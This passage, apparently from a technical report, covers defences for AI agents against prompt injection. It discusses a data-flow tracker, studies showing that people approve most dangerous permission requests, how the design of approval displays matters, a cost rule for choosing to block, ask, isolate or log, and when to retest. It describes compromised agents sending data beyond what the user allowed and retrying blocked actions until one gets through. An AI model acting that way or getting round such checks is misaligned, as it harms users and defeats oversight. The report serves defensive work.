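At 1,000 runs a day, the rates above would produce about 81 alarms a day, of which roughly one would be a real attack. A person could review each alarm, but people do this badly when they have to do it often.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Each session included a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that this kind of fatigue is real but wants more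 independent confirmation of auto mode's safety.

If NeuroTaint flagged 93.5% of attacks and people refused 13.6% of those, only 12.7% of all attacks would be stopped (0.935 × 0.136).

People did better in shorter tests with more frequent problems. Yan asked 34 people without a software background to approve each of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another 35 people could set rules in advance, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was shown, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The comparison isn't exact because the second group saw only the requests its own rules produced, but choosing "ask me" gave little protection.

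The information shown to the person also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that contains raw invoice data, though the user had allowed only totals. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four displays, and half of the requests were unsafe.

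| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show where the data came from and what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

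A tracker can supply the history that the first two displays lack, so its records are useful even when a person makes the decision. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays is uncertain, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Both did equally badly when the problem depended on several earlier steps, with seven of 30 unsafe requests approved with each.

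### Choosing a response at each sink

The choice depends on the error rates at that sink and on what a mistake would cost. Let P be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss from an attack and C the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate action. Blocking is better than allowing if:

> P × L > (1 − P) × C

With P at 1.2%, blocking is worthwhile when L is more than about 85 times C. If a wrong block costs $5 of someone's time, an attack would have to cost more than about $430. An attack on most payments would cost that much, but one on a draft that someone can delete would not.

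| Situation at the sink | Response | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm, and alarms are rare or a wrong block is cheap | Block | Sending a secret to an unknown address |
| Serious harm, alarms are rare, and a person can check the facts | Ask | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Serious harm, and the tracker often misses the relevant kind of flow | Isolate | Running a script that a model wrote after reading the web |
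| Small or reversible harm | Log | Adding a tag to an email |

Isolating an action means limiting what it can do whether or not the tracker raises an alarm, for instance by running it without network access or allowing only a fixed list of recipients. Of the four responses, only isolation still works when the tracker misses the flow.

A blocked action doesn't have to end the run. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts a person or, if nobody is available, stops. Retries need some limit like this because a compromised agent could otherwise keep trying actions until one got through. Logging works best if someone can undo the action, which is why *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends restore points.

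Sometimes the tracker can't determine where data came from. Hossain and colleagues label this case "unknown" instead of treating it as safe, and their system blocked both violations and unknowns. With one agent, this cut harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while the number of harmless runs completed fell only from 104 to 100 of 120. But when part of the record was missing, blocking unknowns reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending unknowns to a person with a note of what is missing. If unknowns are rare, this is a better use of that person's attention than routine approvals.

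The number of approval requests also needs a limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, in effect to avoid the prompts. If a sink produces more requests than people can check carefully, it should block, isolate or log instead.

### When to test again

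| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New framework or library version | The boundary tests and some planted flows of every kind |
| New model | The live planted flows, the replays and the normal traffic |
| New tool, or a change to an existing one | The lists, and planted flows through that tool |
| Regenerated or edited orchestration code | All flows through the changed code, especially those that depend on branches |

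A new model changes how the agent rewords text and which tools it calls, so both error rates can change even if the tracker's code stays the same. A changed tool may return new fields that nobody has labelled.

Sixty independent flows are enough for a quick check after a small change. If the tracker misses 5% of flows, there is a 95% chance that it will miss at least one of the 60. If it misses 1%, that chance is less than half, so a larger change needs the full test again.

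If a model writes a new program for every request, you can't test each one before it runs, but you can measure the error rate on a random sample. That rate applies to programs from the same model with the same instructions and tools, except those it writes after reading hostile text. Those need the label on the program itself.
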